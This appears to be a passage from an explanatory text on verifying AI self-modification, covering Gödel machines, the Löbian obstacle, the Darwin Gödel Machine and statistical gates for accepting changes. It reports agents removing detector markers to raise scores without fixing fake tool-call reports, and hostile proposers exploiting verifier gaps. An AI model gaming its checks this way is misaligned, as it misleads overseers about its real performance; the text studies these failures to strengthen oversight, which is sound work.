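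A loop with a sound verifier is the only scheme that needs no assumption about the proposer, but it is possible only where someone can write a good specification. Elsewhere, developers can combine the schemes. A loop could run tests first, send the code that passes to an independent critic, run any counterexample the critic suggests, and ask a person only about objections that no program can settle.

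### The code and its author's aims

A proposer-verifier loop checks code, not the aims of whoever wrote it. Suppose two AI systems both submit `return sorted(xs)`, one to help and the other to build up a good record before it does something harmful. The verifier has to give both the same verdict. That is the right result for this function, and checking only the code is why Necula and Lee's kernel could safely run code from strangers. But it also means that a long record of accepted changes is weak evidence that a system has good intentions.

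The proposer's aims still affect how far an operator can trust an acceptance. A hostile proposer would look for mistakes that the verifier misses, so a false-acceptance rate $f$ measured on honest mistakes could be far too low. Even with a sound verifier, a hostile proposer could exploit anything that the specification leaves out.

Debate and prover-verifier games are more ambitious because their designers want training to make the systems themselves honest. Irving and colleagues expect debate to be unnecessary after training, since a well-trained system should give the honest answer straight away. But the judge can reward only what it sees. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so its correct, readable solutions as the helpful prover were not evidence of how it would behave as the sneaky one.

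## Loops that change the AI's own code

In some loops the program under change is the proposer itself. An accepted change to a sorting function affects only the code that depends on it. An accepted change to a coding agent's instructions, tools or training code affects every proposal the agent makes afterwards. If $P_k$ is the current proposer and its candidate $c_k$ is a new version of itself, then

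$$P_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } V(c_k, s) = \text{accept} \\ P_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A weaker form of this already exists. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and some of that code presumably helps train or test later versions of Claude.

A bad change can also alter the verifier. Suppose an agent runs each new version of itself five times and compares the median scores, but an accepted change, meant as a simplification, made the median tool use `sorted(set(xs))`, which removes repeated scores. A version that scores 20, 20, 20, 50 and 60 percent has a median of 20, but the tool now returns 50, the median of [20, 50, 60]. The loop therefore favours versions that usually score low and occasionally score high.

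Guarantees about learning systems usually assume that the data and the evaluator don't depend on the learner. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-changing agent breaks this assumption. A guarantee may still hold for such an agent, but its proof no longer applies.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest answer is to demand a proof for every self-change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, for example its total expected reward from the present time $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

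$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, which can be a poor one, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function, including the cost of computing time. It then works as follows:

1. The searcher tries out short programs that build proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they can't produce an invalid one.
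2. Such a program can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's code.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof states that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.
4. If it does, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it can still find a better rewrite later. By proving that switching now is better than keeping the code, it therefore also proves that switching now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

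The design is sound relative to its axioms but far from complete. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove. It also misses those whose proofs it can't find in time.

Requiring proof that a change to an AI's own code is beneficial would rule out nearly all changes to present AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms about how a large neural network responds to a new tool, and nobody has such axioms. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, where some of these researchers work, calls the proof requirement an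 impractical assumption.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Better axioms and unlimited time would still leave a problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action achieves its goal. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule:

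1. The successor will act only after proving in $T$ that its action achieves the goal.
2. The agent wants to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.
3. It can't go through the successor's actions one by one. An agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart, as MIRI's *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains.
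4. It therefore needs a general principle, that whatever $T$ proves about the goal is true. Since the agent reasons in $T$, it has to prove $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$ in $T$ for every such statement $\varphi$.
5. Löb's theorem says that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. With the general principle, $T$ would prove that every action achieves the goal, including harmful ones.

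A trustworthy system can therefore prove the principle only for statements it can already prove, where the agent doesn't need it.

The theorem has a short proof. Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence $\psi$ that refers to its own provability:

$$\psi \Leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \Rightarrow \varphi)$$

If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$ and the right-hand side, $\Box\psi \Rightarrow \varphi$, which together give $\varphi$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box\psi \Rightarrow \Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$, then it proves $\Box\psi \Rightarrow \varphi$. This is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$ and therefore $\varphi$.

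The agent could use a stronger system than its successor uses. If we add to $T$ an axiom that $T$ is sound, an agent that reasons in the enlarged system can approve a successor that reasons in $T$. But that successor can approve only agents that reason in something weaker than $T$, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

An ordinary proof checker can still approve a change to an agent. Lean's kernel can check a proof about a program without proving anything about the kernel's own soundness. The obstacle appears when the new version is allowed to approve later changes using its own proofs.

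### Ways around the obstacle

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a successor that may think but not act, so the first agent doesn't have to endorse all of the successor's judgements in advance. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean barring changes to some of its code, as in a proposer-verifier loop where only the proposer may change.

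Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, allows changes to the verifier, which she calls the gate, but only through another gate one level up. Her demonstration is a programming language that can change its own rules while Lean checks the proofs. One change made a number act as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The gate accepted it on the basis of a proof that expressions that already worked, such as `(+ 1 2)`, keep their meaning. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The proof kernel stays outside the system, and people still have to trust it.

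One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something. The proof above requires that an agent that proves $\psi$ can also prove that it has proved $\psi$, which these agents can't always do. Such agents are a reasonable model of people, but a proof checker can normally confirm that it has checked a proof, so the obstacle remains for agents that rely on ordinary proofs.

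*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with probability, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In its simplest result, an agent chooses its plan for every situation at once. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some plan without self-modification produces the same behaviour. But such an agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust. For an agent that decides case by case, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it has no problems coordinating with itself. They say this comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they present their results as sketches.

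MIRI thinks real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The self-modifying systems that researchers have built avoid the obstacle because they do not prove that their changes are improvements.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their Darwin Gödel Machine changes a coding agent's tools and instructions, while the language model inside the agent stays the same. It began with a simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round works as follows:

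1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and having many offspring lowers it.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark runs and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent first attempts 10 benchmark tasks. Promising agents go on to larger sets, with up to 200 tasks on SWE-bench.
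5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Keeping weaker agents matters, as it does in AlphaEvolve. The best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. The system did worse without the archive. It also did worse when the original agent made all the changes.

The best agents could edit files by replacing a specific piece of text, and they made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. The search had thus found a small proposer-verifier loop of its own. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each benchmark. SWE-bench here means the Verified set, and Polyglot is a set of tasks in several programming languages:

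| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

About a third of the apparent gain on Polyglot disappeared on the full benchmark. A score of 38 percent on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so the highest of dozens of such scores is usually partly luck. The transfer results are the best evidence of real improvement. The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot itself, although it had never been trained or selected on that benchmark.

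These scores don't directly measure whether the agents became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume they did, because changing an agent's code is itself a coding task. The assumption is plausible, but fixing a bug from a clear report is different from deciding which tool a future agent will need.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result, such as a report that all tests had passed. A detector looked for signs of this, using markers that the system inserted when the agent really used a tool. One agent raised its score to 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. But The Decoder reports that in other cases the system removed the markers, which improved the score without solving the problem. The researchers had hidden the detector's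 code while the agents modified themselves, and cheating was more common without this precaution. Hiding the code apparently wasn't enough because the agents could still remove the markers.

The process that selects parents and maintains the archive was fixed. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They found no sign of malicious behaviour.

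Other systems have since changed parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are, and that Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also let the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Editing that procedure could remove bottlenecks in the search, but it also gives the system more ways to access the controls that restrain it.

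### Errors over a long run

A loop that relies on scores will sometimes mistake luck for improvement, and these mistakes add up. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts each useless or harmful change with a probability of 1 percent. If 100 such changes come up, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

After 500 it is over 99 percent. One bad change may be tolerable in an ordinary codebase, but in the agent's own code it can also affect how the agent writes or tests the next change.

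An operator who knows that there will be 100 changes can divide a total error budget $\alpha$ equally among them. A run with no fixed end needs shares that shrink. If the $k$-th change gets $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, the shares for the first $n$ changes add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)} = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right) = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right) < \alpha$$

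The chance of ever accepting a bad change stays below $\alpha$, however long the run lasts. If $\alpha$ is 5 percent, the allowed chance of wrongly accepting a change is 2.5 percent for the first change, about 0.045 percent for the tenth and about 0.0005 percent for the hundredth.

The evidence needed grows much more slowly than these numbers do. We can measure this evidence by betting that the new version is better. We run both versions on fresh tasks and ignore the tasks where they do equally well. We start with one dollar and stake half our money on the new version each time, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, we can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ dollars is at most $\delta$. The first change needs 40 dollars, which takes ten wins in a row. The hundredth needs 202,000 dollars, which takes 31 wins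 in a row. If we lose some of the bets, we need more wins to reach the same amount.

Such a test is "anytime-valid", meaning the operator can check the result after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if the operator checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks favourable.

The tasks have to be fresh, as they do for the 3/n bound. *PACE* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a loop makes hundreds of decisions using the same noisy score. In its experiments with small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, an audit found that a greedy acceptance rule had a false-commit rate of 30 to 100 percent. An anytime-valid test reduced this to about zero. Changes to prompts are the simplest kind of self-modification, so the result may not carry over to agents that rewrite their tools.

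Sengupta combines an error budget with a gate for changes to an agent's instructions and working limits. Old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the gate accepts the new one if

$$L_k - \varepsilon W \geq -\eta$$

Here $L_k$ is a cautious lower estimate of the gain, calculated at the error level the budget allows for change $k$. $W$ measures how much the two versions' scores differ, $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for a changed agent altering the conditions of its own test, and $\eta$ is a small tolerance. If the evidence is too weak, the gate keeps the old version. If $\eta$ is positive, the gate can accept a slightly harmful change, and many small losses could add up without counting as errors.

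The statistical parts come from published work, but Sengupta says it is an open question whether the overall guarantee still holds when the agent itself proposes the changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) simplifies the problem by assuming that users' tasks don't depend on the agent. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed benchmark, but people will probably give a better agent harder tasks.

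Sengupta's experiments don't answer the question either. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, his full system solved more than a control did, four more with one model and five more with another. But he left the gate for self-changes out of these runs because it took too long, and he ran each configuration only once.

Error budgets also protect only against accepting changes that score well by chance. An agent that removes the markers a detector relies on will get a higher score every time the test is repeated.

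### Fixed and changing verifiers

A fixed verifier lets researchers compare the hundredth version of an agent with the first, and keeping it where the agent can't edit it prevents the agent from weakening it. But once most versions pass every test, the scores no longer separate good changes from bad ones. Iyengar's results also suggest that a fixed test suite accepts a larger share of wrong answers as the proposer gets stronger.

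A verifier that improves along with the agent can keep up with it, as the small verifier did in Kirchner and colleagues' training game, but that verifier learned from problems with known answers. If a verifier learns mainly from the agent's own work, the agent can find answers that the verifier overrates, and the verifier can then train on those answers, so that scores rise while the work gets worse.

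Sengupta tries to limit drift by tying a learned evaluator to a fixed reference. Every update includes a pull towards the reference, and a gate rejects updates that depart too far from it. The comparison is with the fixed reference because 100 updates that each look harmless beside the previous one could together change most of the evaluator's verdicts. The method depends on having a good reference. Sengupta's software experiments had no human preferences to use, so the reference was neutral between all strategies. It could limit how strongly the evaluator favoured any strategy, but it couldn't prevent the evaluator from favouring the wrong one.

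Tying a new verifier tightly to the reference also prevents some improvements, because a better verifier has to disagree with the old one wherever the old one was wrong. When they disagree, deciding which is right takes outside evidence, such as a counterexample that anyone can run or a person's judgement.

Adding tests to a verifier is safer than removing or relaxing them. Adding the test [2,2,1] to the sorting suite while keeping the three old tests can't cause a new false acceptance, because every candidate must still pass the old tests. A loop could let the agent add tests on its own but require a person's approval to remove or relax one. The agent could still add a faulty test that rejects correct code, but this would slow the loop down without letting bad changes through.

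As in other loops, the operator should keep the test runner and a set of hidden tasks out of the agent's reach. The operator can also replace the hidden tasks as agents adapt to them. If old and new versions of the agent both attempt the new tasks, their scores remain comparable. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that future self-improving systems could include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.
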